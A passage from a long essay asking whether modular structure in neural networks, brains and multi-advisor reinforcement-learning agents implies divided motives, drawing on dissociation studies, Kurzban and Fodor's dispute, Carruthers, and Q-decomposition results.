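These were toy networks, and Béna and Goodman defined the two groups in advance, so they could have missed specialised sets of neurons that cut across both. They also note that Q may not be the best measure of structure. Their result still shows that separate wiring doesn't guarantee separate functions. Wiring remains some evidence of function, because specialisation rose as the connections became sparser. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) makes a similar point about architecture,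 and also reports that groups of neurons in a standard network can specialise if they compete during training, without explicit constraints on the network's architecture.

### Mixed units without mixed functions

A network can have modules even if every unit does a bit of everything. Suppose a network tracks motion and colour with two units. The activity of unit 1 is motion plus colour, and the activity of unit 2 is motion minus colour. Both units respond to both things, and removing either one damages both. But the sum of the two activities depends only on motion, and the difference depends only on colour. We can therefore delete the colour and keep the motion by setting the difference to zero while leaving the sum unchanged.

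On a graph with one unit on each axis, the sum and the difference are the same axes turned by 45 degrees, so a rotation separates motion from colour. A rotation is not enough if unit 1 is motion plus colour and unit 2 is colour alone. Motion is then unit 1 minus unit 2, and colour is unit 2. Those two directions are not at right angles, so separating them requires a method that doesn't keep the axes perpendicular.

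Saha and colleagues turn this idea into a series of tests, each of which divides the activity into a part for function A, a part for function B and a remainder. The first allows only permutations, which sort the units into lists, so it can succeed only if different units do different jobs. The second allows orthogonal transformations, which include rotations. The third allows reversible linear transformations, which can also stretch and slant the activity up to a limit. Every permutation is orthogonal and every orthogonal transformation is linear, so each test is more permissive than the one before.

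Saha and colleagues applied these tests to networks of 256 units that had learned eleven tasks, each with over 95% accuracy. In the Anti task, the network receives a stimulus in one direction and must respond in the opposite one. In DM1, it receives two overlapping stimuli and must identify the stronger. They chose these two tasks because they have no computation in common.

The networks differed in the fixed function each unit applies to its summed input. Some used softplus, whose output never falls below zero, and others used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. In the softplus networks, 74% of the units specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. Yang and colleagues, who introduced the selectivity measure in 2019, had concluded from a similar difference that tanh networks lacked modular structure.

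To test this, Saha and colleagues removed each part in turn while the network was running and recorded the loss of accuracy on both tasks. Their dissociation score takes the smaller of the two intended losses and subtracts the larger of the two unintended ones, with a minimum of 0. For example, suppose removing part A costs 60 points on task A and 10 on task B, while removing part B costs 50 points on task B and 5 on task A. The score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. For Anti and DM1 they found:

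| How they divided the activity | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| By unit, using selectivity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal decomposition | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear decomposition | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, no division by units worked. Even a computer search for a better way to sort the units reached a score of only 0.08. Rotating the activity revealed a separation that wasn't visible in individual units, and allowing axes that weren't perpendicular improved it. For softplus, the linear score is slightly lower than the orthogonal one, even though every rotation is also a linear transformation, so the search evidently doesn't always find the best division. A low score may therefore mean that the search missed a better division.

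The opposite worry is that the method finds divisions too easily. Saha and colleagues train the decomposition itself, adjusting it until each part contains enough information for its task. They keep the version in which removing parts has the largest selective effects in a check during training. A flexible enough transformation might create a separation that the network did not have.

Their controls make this unlikely for the task networks. In ten other networks, which had to judge either motion or colour, the trained decompositions scored 0.26 on average. Random decompositions with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009, and those trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. The method also failed, as it should, when Saha and colleagues paired DM1 with a version of itself that included a delay. The best score was about 0.05 because the two tasks share most of their computation.

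The evidence from larger models is weaker. Saha and colleagues report that image models separate content from style and that language models separate grammar from meaning, but these results rest largely on retrieval, or looking up an item's nearest neighbours. They rendered 100 scenes in 100 artistic styles and found each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each part of the activity. In one image model, neighbours in the "style" part shared the picture's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the "content" part did. Neighbours in the "content" part shared its content about five times as often as those in the "style" part. Sorting the units gave almost no advantage either way. The ResNets, a family of image models, were an exception, with poor style retrieval from every part.

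Retrieval shows how a model arranges information, but the model may not use that arrangement. In the motion and colour networks, for example, Saha and colleagues found a single direction of activity that accounted for 77% of the variation in motion strength, but removing it changed the networks' accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They suggest that the next step for image models is to remove the content part and see whether object recognition fails while texture judgments do not.

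If two functions have separable directions, someone can alter one and leave the other alone by intervening along its direction instead of on particular units. But separable directions are not separate components. Both functions may involve all the same neurons, in which case removing neurons could not separate them.

### Selective damage without separate parts

The traditional evidence for modules in the human brain comes from patients. A patient who can do task B but not task A shows a single dissociation, which is weak evidence that the tasks use different parts of the brain. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) illustrates why with the example of a damaged knee. Someone with this injury may walk normally but be unable to run, because both activities use the knee but running demands more of it.

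In a double dissociation, a second patient has the reverse problem. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a classic pair of patients from research on reading. One patient, KT, could read all regular and made-up words but only 47% of irregular words. The other, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists inferred that one module stores whole words and another applies the rules of spelling.

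A single system can sometimes produce this pattern when one patient has lost more of it than the other. Suppose light damage reduces performance to 70% on task 1 and 90% on task 2, and heavy damage reduces it to 50% and 20%. The lightly damaged patient does better on task 2 than on task 1, and the heavily damaged patient does the reverse, even though both tasks use the same resource. We can detect this case because the lightly damaged patient outperforms the other on both tasks. In a strong, or crossover, dissociation, each patient outperforms the other on one task.

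Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, used a network to argue that double dissociations need not come from separate modules. The network learned to pronounce 40 words by turning each word's letters into a pattern of semantic features, such as being soft or having legs, and then turning that pattern into sounds. A set of "clean-up" units nudged an imperfect pattern of features towards the correct one. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract words.

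Plaut did not build separate parts for concrete and abstract words into his network, but damage in different places could impair one kind more than the other. The network had more trouble with abstract words when he removed connections leading from the letters, and more trouble with concrete words when he removed connections to the clean-up units for meaning. Bullinaria cites real patients who show the same contrast. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and another read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

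Bullinaria accepts these results but thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". Concrete words, which have many features, rely more on the clean-up units, while abstract words rely more on the direct connections. Damage in different places therefore has different effects, much as the traditional inference assumes. But a psychologist who used that inference to label the two locations the "abstract module" and the "concrete module" would misunderstand both, because the locations differ in how they process a pattern.

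A further finding is harder to explain in this way. Malharin and colleagues point out that random damage to either location in Plaut's network could produce either deficit, depending on which connections were lost. They looked for the same effect in a simpler network, in which letters connect directly to semantic features and the features connect to one another. They trained ten of these networks, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random.

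After damage to the connections from letters to meaning, most of the hundred simulated patients had more trouble with abstract words, but at every level of damage some had more trouble with concrete words. Damage to one set of connections had therefore produced deficits in both directions. Damage to the connections among the features caused more trouble with concrete words.

This test is easy to pass because Malharin and colleagues needed only one simulated patient on each side, and among a hundred randomly damaged networks some will fall on the unusual side by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes this objection to the inference, arguing that the apparent double dissociations in its own single-route network are the two tails of a bell curve. Neuropsychologists often study rare patients because their deficits are striking, so they may also be sampling from the tails. Plaut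 raised the same concern about single-case studies.

In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater damaged small networks that had learned two tasks and asked whether the resulting dissociations would also appear in larger networks. In Bullinaria's account of their later work, the double dissociations turned into single ones as the networks became larger and more distributed. In a small network, a single neuron can contribute so much to an answer that it acts as a module by itself, and removing it can ruin some answers while sparing others. Avoiding this effect may take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden neurons as the task requires.

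The single dissociations that remained arose because regular items survive more damage than exceptions. Regular items, such as words that follow the usual rules of pronunciation, support one another during training, so a network learns them earlier and more securely. When Bullinaria and Chater removed neurons, removed connections, shrank all the weights or added random noise, the network tended to lose the exceptions first.

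Bullinaria later got a strong double dissociation from a fully distributed network, though he had to arrange the conditions carefully. He trained networks on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, and presented the irregular ones more often. Frequent practice, like regularity, protects an item from damage, so it partly made up for the irregularity. When the irregular items appeared about 30 times as often, light damage mostly destroyed regular items and heavy damage mostly destroyed irregular ones. By comparing networks that had lost neurons with networks that had lost connections, he could produce a full crossover.

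He concludes that valid strong dissociations don't arise in fully distributed networks unless something like frequency is confounded with the difference under study. This offers limited reassurance, because such confounds occur naturally in language. Rare irregular words tend to disappear or become regular, so the irregular words that survive are mostly common. His simulations also used simple networks with one hidden layer, and he concedes that failing to find a counterexample is less conclusive than finding one.

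Brains need not be fully distributed, either. Bullinaria repeats the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's example of the visual cortex, which is laid out as a map of what we see. Damage at one place on the map can blind a patient to one part of the scene, and damage at another place can blind a second patient to a different part. This is a double dissociation, even though the map does not divide naturally into modules.

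Chater concluded that double dissociation is not, as a general principle, a reliable way to uncover the structure of the mind, and that each case must be judged on its merits. A double dissociation can still support separate modules as the best explanation, though it cannot prove them. Networks like Plaut's add rival explanations, which may be better or worse in a particular case. If two patients show a strong crossover on tasks matched for frequency and difficulty, and their damage is in different places, separate modules may well be the best explanation. If the evidence is one unusual patient at each extreme of a large sample, chance may explain it just as well.

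Failing to find a double dissociation is also only weak evidence that two functions are inseparable. In the tanh networks, removing selected units gave a dissociation score of exactly zero, even though the two tasks used partly separable directions. A stroke kills neurons, so a brain organised in the same way would lose both abilities together.

The functions in all these experiments were tasks, such as recognising a digit or reading a word, or kinds of content, such as style and grammar, and none of the experiments tested a motive. Béna and Goodman's two groups recognised different digits to produce the same answer, and they would not have had different aims even if they had specialised perfectly. To show that a network had separate motives, a researcher would need to remove one part and find that the network stopped pursuing one outcome while still able to achieve it.

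## The argument from a modular mind to a divided self

Plato argued for separate motives long before anyone could damage part of a network and see which goals it stopped pursuing. In Book IV of the *Republic*, Socrates begins with the principle that the same thing cannot do opposites at the same time, in the same respect and toward the same object. Apparent exceptions involve different parts or different respects. When a man stands still and waves his arms, his arms are moving and his legs are at rest. A spinning top is at rest along its axis and moving around its edge.

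Socrates then considers people who are thirsty but refuse to drink. Thirst pulls them toward the drink while something else holds them back. These are opposites, so they can't both come from the same thing, and the soul must have at least two parts. Socrates calls the source of the thirst appetite. The refusal comes from calculation, so he calls its source reason. The philosopher Luke Roelofs's *You are both one self and many selves* retells Plato's case of Leontius, who wanted to look at a pile of corpses but was also disgusted by them. He finally looked, shouting angrily at his own eyes. Plato traced the anger to a third part, spirit.

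The spinning top suggests a way to resist the argument. A thirsty man might want a drink because it is wet and refuse it because it is dirty. He would want it in one respect and refuse it in another, and one undivided mind could do both, just as someone can like a job for its pay and dislike it for its hours. The argument may also imply too many parts. If a man wants cake and also wants to save room for ice cream, two of his appetites oppose each other, so appetite would need parts of its own. Any two desires that ever conflicted would likewise have to belong to different parts.

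Roelofs thinks the argument's force depends on what a self is. If a self is a "persona", something like a personality or a set of values that emerges from mental processes, one person may well contain several conflicting selves. If it is the "substrate" that makes those processes possible, the conflict takes place within a single self. A brain is closer to a substrate than to a persona, so a person could be in conflict with herself without having a brain in separate pieces.

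### From parts to conflict

A modern argument goes in the opposite direction. Plato observed a conflict and inferred parts, while the psychologist Robert Kurzban, in *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*, starts with the parts and expects conflict. The book is a popular one, and it builds on an academic article that Kurzban wrote with Athena Aktipis in 2007. The argument is roughly this:

1. The mind consists of many specialised modules, which evolved to do different jobs.
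2. Modules hold their own information, so they can disagree.
3. Nothing oversees them all.
4. Therefore there is no unitary self with one consistent set of preferences.

Kurzban concludes that there is no "I" in any of us, only "a contentious 'we'".

Kurzban has a good deal of evidence that people are inconsistent. One of his examples is people who lock their refrigerators at night. Suppose Ana locks hers at nine o'clock because she doesn't want to eat at midnight, but when midnight comes, she wants to. If she had one steady set of preferences, she wouldn't need the lock. People can also sincerely disapprove of cheating and still cheat. Kurzban told WHYY, in *Brain easily accommodates hypocrisy, deceit*, that one part of the mind leads people to condemn others for breaking moral rules, while other parts are designed to make them do things that bring them certain advantages.

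Self-deception is perhaps the best case for Kurzban's view. When Tom lies to Ana, he knows the truth and she doesn't, but to lie to himself he seems to have to both know the truth and not know it. The puzzle disappears if one module holds the accurate information while the module that handles communication with other people holds a more flattering version. In *And a Machiavellian Spin Doctor Shall Lead Them from the Spotlight*, Mather and Hurst (2010) describe this second module, which Kurzban compares to a press secretary. It can manage the person's public image better if damaging information never reaches it. In *Two problems with "self-deception"*, Kurzban (2011) accepts that being wrong can be useful in social life, but doubts that there is a self for anyone to deceive.

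Mather and Hurst add a 1974 experiment in which men who had crossed a frightening bridge mistook their fear for attraction to the woman running the study. They suggest that a module for reproduction had more influence on the men's response than a module for detecting danger. This is weaker evidence than the case of self-deception, because a single system that noticed a pounding heart and had to guess the cause could make the same mistake.

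The locked refrigerator also has a rival explanation. Pitis's procrastinator would pay for a lock on the games cupboard, but a single system that discounts play faster than work could produce all her choices. A 2011 review in Times Higher Education recommended the book but said it presented research findings selectively.

Much of this evidence also depends on inferring parts from conflict, as Plato did. This inference is reasonable if modules explain the conflict better than the alternatives do. But anyone who believes in modules because people are inconsistent needs separate evidence for the modules before using them as a further reason to think that people are inconsistent.

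### What a module has to be

In *Practical reasoning in a modular mind*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers gives three reasons to think that the mind is modular throughout, a view known as massive modularity. First, studies of animals, children and people with brain damage, including double dissociations, suggest that the mind contains specialised systems. Second, evolution tends to produce specialised solutions to specific problems. Third, a process that had to consult everything a person knows before reaching any conclusion would never finish, so each process must work with limited information.

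How much this proves depends on what "module" means. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, say that evolutionary psychologists mean only a mechanism with a function. For example, one proposed module detects cheating. It takes in events in which someone tries to get a benefit without giving what is required in return, and it sends a signal to other systems that deal with exploitation. To show that this module exists, a researcher has to show that people have a mechanism that does this job, but not that the mechanism works alone.

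In this sense, it is hard to see how the mind could not be modular. Pietraszewski and Wertz compare it to the digestive system. That system has a function, and so do the small intestine, the tiny projections that line it and the still tinier projections on those, so there is no correct number of mechanisms to count. Mechanisms can also share components, just as the different processes of making a chair and making a canoe may use the same saw.

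Understood this way, the premise that the mind consists of modules is very likely true, but it does little to support a divided self. Digestion involves many mechanisms, and nobody concludes from this that they conflict. Specialised parts can work on the same task, share most of their information and never conflict.

For parts of the mind to disagree, Kurzban needs modules that don't share all their information. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had defined modules in much this way in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), as "encapsulated", meaning that they can't use most of what the person knows. His standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who has measured the lines and knows they are equal still sees one as longer. The visual system evidently doesn't use the measurement, so two parts of one mind disagree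 about a simple fact.

This is good evidence for encapsulation, but not for the claim that the module evolved in its present form. A 2011 letter to the London Review of Books pointed out that the Melanesians tested on an 1898 expedition were less prone to the illusion than Europeans. One explanation is that Europeans grow up among buildings with right-angled corners. If so, experience helps set up the module, even if knowledge can't correct it afterwards.

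Fodor accepted encapsulation in perception, but in a scathing review of Kurzban's book in the same magazine he called it absurd to extend it to the whole mind. Kurzban explains contradictory beliefs by putting each in a separate module, so that nothing in the person believes both. Fodor objects that this explains too much. Suppose Tom believes that the shop closes at six and that it is now half past six. He will normally combine the two beliefs and stay at home. If separate modules held these beliefs and exchanged little information, he might well set off for the shop. People sometimes fail to combine what they know, but a theory of the mind also has to explain why they usually succeed.

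Kurzban can reply that he never accepted Fodor's definition of a module. Barrett and Kurzban (2006) argue for a broader one in *Modularity in cognition*, and Kurzban's book describes the modules as interacting systems, so they can share the information that lets Tom stay at home. But the more freely modules share information, the less reason there is to expect them to disagree. If Kurzban wants the disagreement to follow from the design of the mind, he needs barriers between the modules, and he then has to answer Fodor by explaining how people combine their beliefs.

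### Who is in charge

Fodor's own explanation is that the mind has an executive. He once wrote that if a community of computers lived in his head, somebody had better be in charge, and "by God, it had better be me." Kurzban quotes this in an excerpt from his book, published in 2011, and says he doesn't really know what Fodor means by "somebody", "in charge" or "me". He warns against assuming that the conscious modules run everything. People have no experience of the calculations that turn light on the retina into a visible world, for example, and he guesses that conscious modules do only a small part of the mind's work.

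This reply draws on an old worry that if a little person inside the head watches everything and decides what to do, something inside the little person must do the same, and so on without end. Kurzban is right to reject such a figure. But the executive in Fodor's review does much less. When it finds P and Q on the list of a person's beliefs, it adds "P and Q" to the list. A few lines of computer code could do that, so it doesn't require a little person.

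Fodor argues that this modest job matters a great deal because people need an executive to draw rational inferences, rational inferences to act coherently, and coherent action to succeed as often as they do. He admits that people aren't always rational, but thinks they very often are when a lot is at stake. Kurzban could dispute this, since people also contradict themselves about their health and their marriages. He could also grant that something in the mind combines beliefs and call it one more module. That would fit his denial that anyone in the brain is in charge, but would contradict the stronger claim that nothing brings the modules' results together.

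The same problem arises for preferences. According to Fodor, Kurzban argues for modules in the book by pointing out that tastes depend on circumstances. Someone may like wine but not at breakfast, and coffee but not while drinking tea. A single list of preferences would need an entry for every situation, so Kurzban proposes modules that switch on and off. Fodor calls this a bookkeeping error, because the modules would multiply as fast as the entries.

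Replacing a list of preferences with modules does not by itself make the description of a mind shorter. Ten yes-or-no facts about a situation can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so a list with an entry for each combination needs 1,024 entries, and a mind with a module for each needs 1,024 modules. Kurzban could manage with ten modules, one for each fact, if something combined their outputs. But with the same combining rule, the list could also be cut to ten preferences. The reduction comes from the rule, and a mind with no unified preferences is supposed to lack a rule that combines everything.

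According to Kurzban's *Modularity and decision making*, the cues available to a person determine which specialised system handles a decision. This needs no overseer, but the person's choices could still follow a stable rule. Maria, who goes to the gym after three days without exercise and to her balcony otherwise, might have one module for exercise and another for fresh air, with the number of days since she last exercised determining which one handles the decision.

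### Confusing levels of analysis

Pietraszewski and Wertz think that Fodor and the evolutionary psychologists were never really disagreeing about modules, because they were describing the mind at different levels. Their three levels are:

- **Intentional.** The description is of a person who sees, wants, remembers and decides.
- **Functional.** The description is of mechanisms, each of which turns certain inputs into certain outputs.
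- **Implementational.** The description is of physical things, such as cells and the signals between them.

All three kinds of description can apply to a patient's back pain without competing. The patient gives an intentional description when she tells her doctor that her back hurts. The doctor gives a functional one by explaining that a nerve whose job is to relay pain signals is misfiring, and relies on a physical one when prescribing a drug to reduce the swelling that is pinching the nerve.

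Pietraszewski and Wertz place Fodor's modules at the intentional level. They read him as counting anything outside the control of "you" as a module, which is why knowing about an illusion doesn't stop you from seeing it. They call a mind made only of such modules a "many headed monster". But evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where there is no "you" for a module to be cut off from. At that level, even the sense of being a single "I" comes from a collection of mechanisms.

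This resolves much of the dispute, but not all of it. Pietraszewski and Wertz say that encapsulation makes no sense as a built-in property of a mechanism, because no mechanism has access to everything and so all are equally encapsulated. But one mechanism can have access to far more information than another, and Carruthers defines a module partly as a mechanism that lacks access to most of the information elsewhere in the mind. Fodor's executive can also be described functionally, as something that takes in two beliefs and produces a third. His question about how people combine their beliefs therefore remains, whatever we call the parts.

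The distinction also creates a difficulty for Kurzban, even though Pietraszewski and Wertz are defending his side. His premises describe mechanisms, but his conclusion is about persons and what they prefer. Pietraszewski and Wertz note that a drawing of the vanilla molecule can leave out the taste without being incomplete. By the same reasoning, a list of mechanisms with no "I" on it doesn't show that there is no "I". On Dennett's view, whether Ana has one set of preferences depends on what she would choose in a wide range of situations, and a list of her modules doesn't settle that. Calling the modules "a contentious 'we'" adds to the difficulty, because it treats each mechanism as a small person with its own opinions.

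Wiring belongs to the implementational level, so it is a further step away. Mather and Hurst point out that a psychologist's modules need not have a specific physical centre. Even if Kurzban were right about every module, a map of the brain's connections might not show them, and a group of neurons on the map might not be one of his modules.

### How modules could reach one decision

Carruthers accepts massive modularity but still thinks that a person as a whole can reason about what to do. He starts with a module that some animals might have, which takes in the strongest current desire and looks for a way to satisfy it. If the animal wants water, the module searches for a belief about how to get it, such as "if I go to the stream, I will get water". It then checks whether the animal knows how to go to the stream and can do so now. If so, the animal goes. If not, the module looks for something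 that would make going to the stream possible. After a set number of steps without success, it moves on to the next strongest desire.

This module accepts beliefs and desires about any subject, so it can serve the whole animal. It is still a module in Carruthers's sense because it can do very little with these inputs. It can follow chains of "if" statements but can't join two beliefs with "and". No part of the system needs to understand the animal's life as a whole.

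The next step in the argument is mental rehearsal, in which the animal imagines a plan before acting and feeds the imagined result back into its other modules. Some modules predict further consequences, and others respond with desire or aversion. Carruthers's example is a chimpanzee that knows where some food is hidden but expects a dominant animal to follow her and take it. She walks the other way and starts digging. When the dominant animal pushes her aside to dig there, she runs back and eats the food.

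Carruthers suggests that an animal could compare plans by monitoring its bodily reactions to each imagined consequence and adding them up. Suppose the chimpanzee's reaction to the thought of eating is worth 6, to losing a fight −8 and to a detour −1. Going straight to the food scores 6 − 8 = −2, and the detour scores 6 − 1 = 5, so she takes the detour. Her hunger and her fear may come from different modules, but a common rule trades them off, much as the arbiter did in the agent with four Q-networks. As evidence that people also rely on such reactions, Carruthers cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's patients with frontal brain damage, who can make sensible judgments about what to do but fail to act on them.

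People can also ask which of their goals matters more, and Carruthers explains this with language. A language module can combine the outputs of other modules in a single sentence and feed that sentence back to them as inner speech. A woman who wants both a promotion and more time with her children can turn these desires into the statements "The promotion would be good" and "More time with the children would be good." She can then reason about them as she would about any other facts, perhaps using a belief that family comes before work. Carruthers can give the same explanation in answer to Fodor's question about combining beliefs. Fodor might reply that a system able to join any two thoughts is an executive, and they may then disagree about little more than what to call it.

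A judgment about what is best still has to move her to act. Carruthers proposes that people have an innate desire to do whatever they judge best. Alternatively, they may turn "this would be best" into "this is what I must do", which would engage a module that already produces desires to meet obligations. Either way, the new desire competes with others and sometimes loses. If the woman judges that she should go home but stays at the office, her desire for the promotion was stronger than her desire to do what is best. Philosophers call this weakness of will. She is in conflict, and her judgment and her behaviour rank her options differently, but a stable rule may still determine what she does.

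Carruthers calls his account the merest sketch, and its evolutionary story is speculative. The account also relies on his earlier argument that modules can explain flexible thinking about facts. But it doesn't have to be true of humans to count against the argument for a divided self. If a mind could have specialised modules and no overseer but still weigh its desires by one rule, that argument's premises don't guarantee its conclusion.

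### Possible conflict and actual conflict

Kurzban's claims vary in strength. Mather and Hurst quote his book's claim that the mind's modular design "guarantees hypocrisy." He told WHYY only that modules have different jobs and that "sometimes these jobs conflict."

The weaker claim, that modules make inconsistent preferences possible, still holds. Suppose three modules rank options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, and cues determine which module decides. If the first module makes every choice, the person always prefers A to B and B to C. If the first module chooses between A and B, the second between B and C, and the third between C and A, the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no single ranking fits these choices. The modules and their rankings are the same in both cases, and neither case has an overseer, so whether the person is inconsistent depends on how cues assign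 choices to modules.

The stronger claim would need much more evidence about particular choices. To explain Ana's behaviour with the refrigerator as a conflict between modules, a researcher would have to find that one module favours eating and another favours leaving the food alone, and that the hour or the smell of food changes which one controls what she does. The researcher would also have to rule out a single system that values food more when it is close. Even if the modules did conflict, Ana might not have two ultimate aims, because parts that work against each other can still serve one purpose.

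## Modular systems that pursue one objective

For over twenty years, engineers have built agents whose parts each learn only from their own reward. Under the right conditions, these agents behave exactly as a single undivided learner would. They are a stronger counterexample to the inference that a system with modules has rival motives than systems whose parts all learn from the same reward. When the parts share a reward, a defender of the inference can reply that they never sought different things.

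### Adding up separate rewards

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) build a complex agent from simpler subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. In each situation, every subagent computes a Q-value for each available action, based on its own reward. An arbiter adds these values and takes the action with the highest total, as in the agent that kept four internal supplies in balance.

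Suppose a robot has one subagent with a reward for finding fuel and another with a reward for avoiding damage, and they report these values:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Safety | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The robot takes the middle path, which neither subagent ranks first. If each subagent had named only its best action, the arbiter would have received "left" and "right" and had no basis for choosing the middle. Russell and Zimdars say their design has advantages over those in which subagents recommend actions, and this is an obvious one.

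The accuracy of the total depends on the estimates in it. A Q-value includes future reward, so it depends on an assumption about what the agent will do next, and two standard learning rules make different assumptions. Q-learning assumes that the agent's next action will be the best one for the learner's own reward. Sarsa (state, action, reward, state, action) uses the action that the agent actually takes next. The two assumptions mostly agree when an agent has only one learner, because that learner controls the agent, but in a modular system the arbiter controls the agent instead of the subagents.

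Russell and Zimdars found that the agent as a whole reaches the best possible policy for the total reward if every subagent uses Sarsa, but generally doesn't if every subagent uses Q-learning.

### Two ways to take a maximum

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, trace the failure to the order of two operations. They call the subagents advisers. The value of an action to the whole agent is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The best next action is the one with the highest total across advisers, so the correct value is

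reward now + γ × max(Q₁ + Q₂ + …)

Advisers that use Q-learning each take their own maximum first, and the arbiter then adds the results:

reward now + γ × (max Q₁ + max Q₂ + …)

The second value is never lower than the first, and is higher whenever no single action is best for every adviser. It counts rewards that the agent can't collect together, because the agent can take only one action at a time.

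In the simplest example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent stands between two rewards. Going left earns adviser 1's reward and ends the task, and going right does the same for adviser 2. Staying put earns nothing and leaves the agent with the same three choices. Suppose both rewards are 1 and the discount factor is 0.9.

If the advisers are self-centred, meaning that they use Q-learning, adviser 1 values staying put for one step at 0.9, based on the agent going left on the next step. Adviser 2 also values staying at 0.9, based on the agent going right. Staying therefore totals 1.8. Going left is worth 1 to adviser 1 and nothing to adviser 2, for a total of 1, and going right also totals 1. So the agent stays, and because nothing has changed on the next step, it keeps staying and never collects either reward.

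Now suppose the advisers base their estimates on the arbiter's choices, so both assume the same next action. If that action is to go left, staying is worth 0.9 to adviser 1 and nothing to adviser 2. If it is to go right, the values are swapped. The total is 0.9 either way, so the agent acts immediately.

| | Stay | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-centred advisers | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Advisers that track the arbiter | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

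The wiring, the rewards and the arbiter are identical in the two cases, so someone with a full wiring diagram and a list of every part's rewards couldn't say whether the agent would move.

Advisers that track the arbiter can also recover from a wrong initial estimate. Suppose they begin with the mistaken total of 1.8 for staying. The agent stays, and the advisers learn that staying leads to more staying. If each update fully replaces the old estimate, the total shrinks by a tenth each time. After six updates it is 0.96, which is less than 1, so the agent moves.

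The stuck agent resembles Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old philosophical puzzle that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. Laroche and colleagues mention the resemblance but point out that the cause is different. The donkey is stuck because its options are tied, which a coin toss would fix, whereas the agent stays because staying has a strictly higher total than either alternative. It would get stuck even if adviser 1's reward were 3 and adviser 2's were 1, since staying would then be worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and going left only 3.

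This agent is deadlocked because its self-centred advisers are wrong about a matter of fact. One estimate assumes that the agent is about to go left, and the other that it is about to go right. Harsanyi's theorem excludes such disagreement by requiring everyone to use the same probabilities. Knowing that the modules have separate rewards could lead someone to describe the agent as torn between two motives, but the version that moves has the same two rewards.

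The advisers' estimates may not even have to be accurate, so long as they share an assumption. Under a third learning rule, which Laroche and colleagues also analyse, every estimate rests on the same false assumption, that the agent will act at random from the next step on. In the example, the total for staying comes to about 0.86, so the agent moves. However, the agent plans badly, because a plan that needs ten good moves in a row looks nearly worthless if the moves will be random.

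### When several learners equal one

Laroche and colleagues also prove that advisers can match a single learner exactly. Suppose every adviser sees the full state of the world. After each step, an adviser moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new one:

new Qⱼ = (1 − α) × old Qⱼ + α × [rⱼ + γQⱼ(next state, arbiter's best action)]

Here rⱼ is the adviser's own reward. This is the Sarsa rule, except that it uses the arbiter's best action even when the agent takes a different action to explore.

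If we add up these equations for all the advisers, the old estimates sum to the old total and the rewards sum to the total reward. The last terms sum to the total value of the arbiter's best action in the next state. But the arbiter's best action is by definition the one with the highest total, so this sum is the maximum of the total. The result is

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × [r + γ max Q(next state)]

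which is the Q-learning rule for one learner whose reward is the sum of all the advisers' rewards. If the single learner starts from the same total values and has the same experiences, its estimates will match the advisers' total after every update. If both agents break ties in the same way, nobody could tell from their choices which one had the advisers.

Each part of this agent does its own job for its own reward, but the agent has one stable rule for trading the rewards off. So each adviser has its own objective, and the agent as a whole has one. A researcher could confirm both by changing the fuel reward. This would directly alter only the fuel adviser's reward signal, but it could change the robot's route, and the new route would again be the best one for the new total reward.

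An adviser of this kind also probably does not pursue its reward at all. It forecasts how much of that reward will arrive, given what the arbiter does, and learning adjusts the forecast to make it more accurate, not to get more of the reward. The design would be much less stable if learning did adjust forecasts to get more reward. In the robot example, a fuel adviser that learned to report whatever brought it the most fuel might report 50 for going left instead of 5. The totals would then be 50, 8 and 5, and the robot would go left. If the safety adviser learned to do the same, the totals would reflect which adviser exaggerated more. Separate rewards are therefore more worrying when the parts learn how to influence the arbiter than when they only learn to predict.

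The proof requires every adviser to observe the full state, which removes one of the design's main advantages, that each module can track only part of it. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) illustrates this advantage with a rabbit, some food and a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. A learner that tracks all three positions has 25³ = 15,625 possible states to handle. If one module tracks only the rabbit and the food, and another only the rabbit and the wolf, each has 25² = 625.

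With such limited views, advisers that track the arbiter are not generally guaranteed to settle on stable values. The food module receives no information about the wolf, so it can't account for the times the rabbit runs away from a meal, and the arbiter's policy keeps changing as the other module learns. The values of self-centred advisers are certain to settle if each adviser's observations are enough to predict its next ones, but they may settle on values that keep the agent standing still.

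### Forty advisers in a maze

Laroche and colleagues tested these learning rules in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves around a maze with 76 positions, earning 1 point for each fruit and losing 10 for touching either of two ghosts, which move at random. Each position except the starting one has a 50% chance of holding a fruit, so a perfect game scores 37.5 points on average. The game has about 10²⁸ possible states, far too many to list in a table.

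The system had an adviser for every possible fruit and one for each ghost, and about 40 were active at the start of a game. A fruit adviser received only the player's position, so it had 76 states to learn about. A ghost adviser received the positions of the player and its assigned ghost, so it had 5,776.

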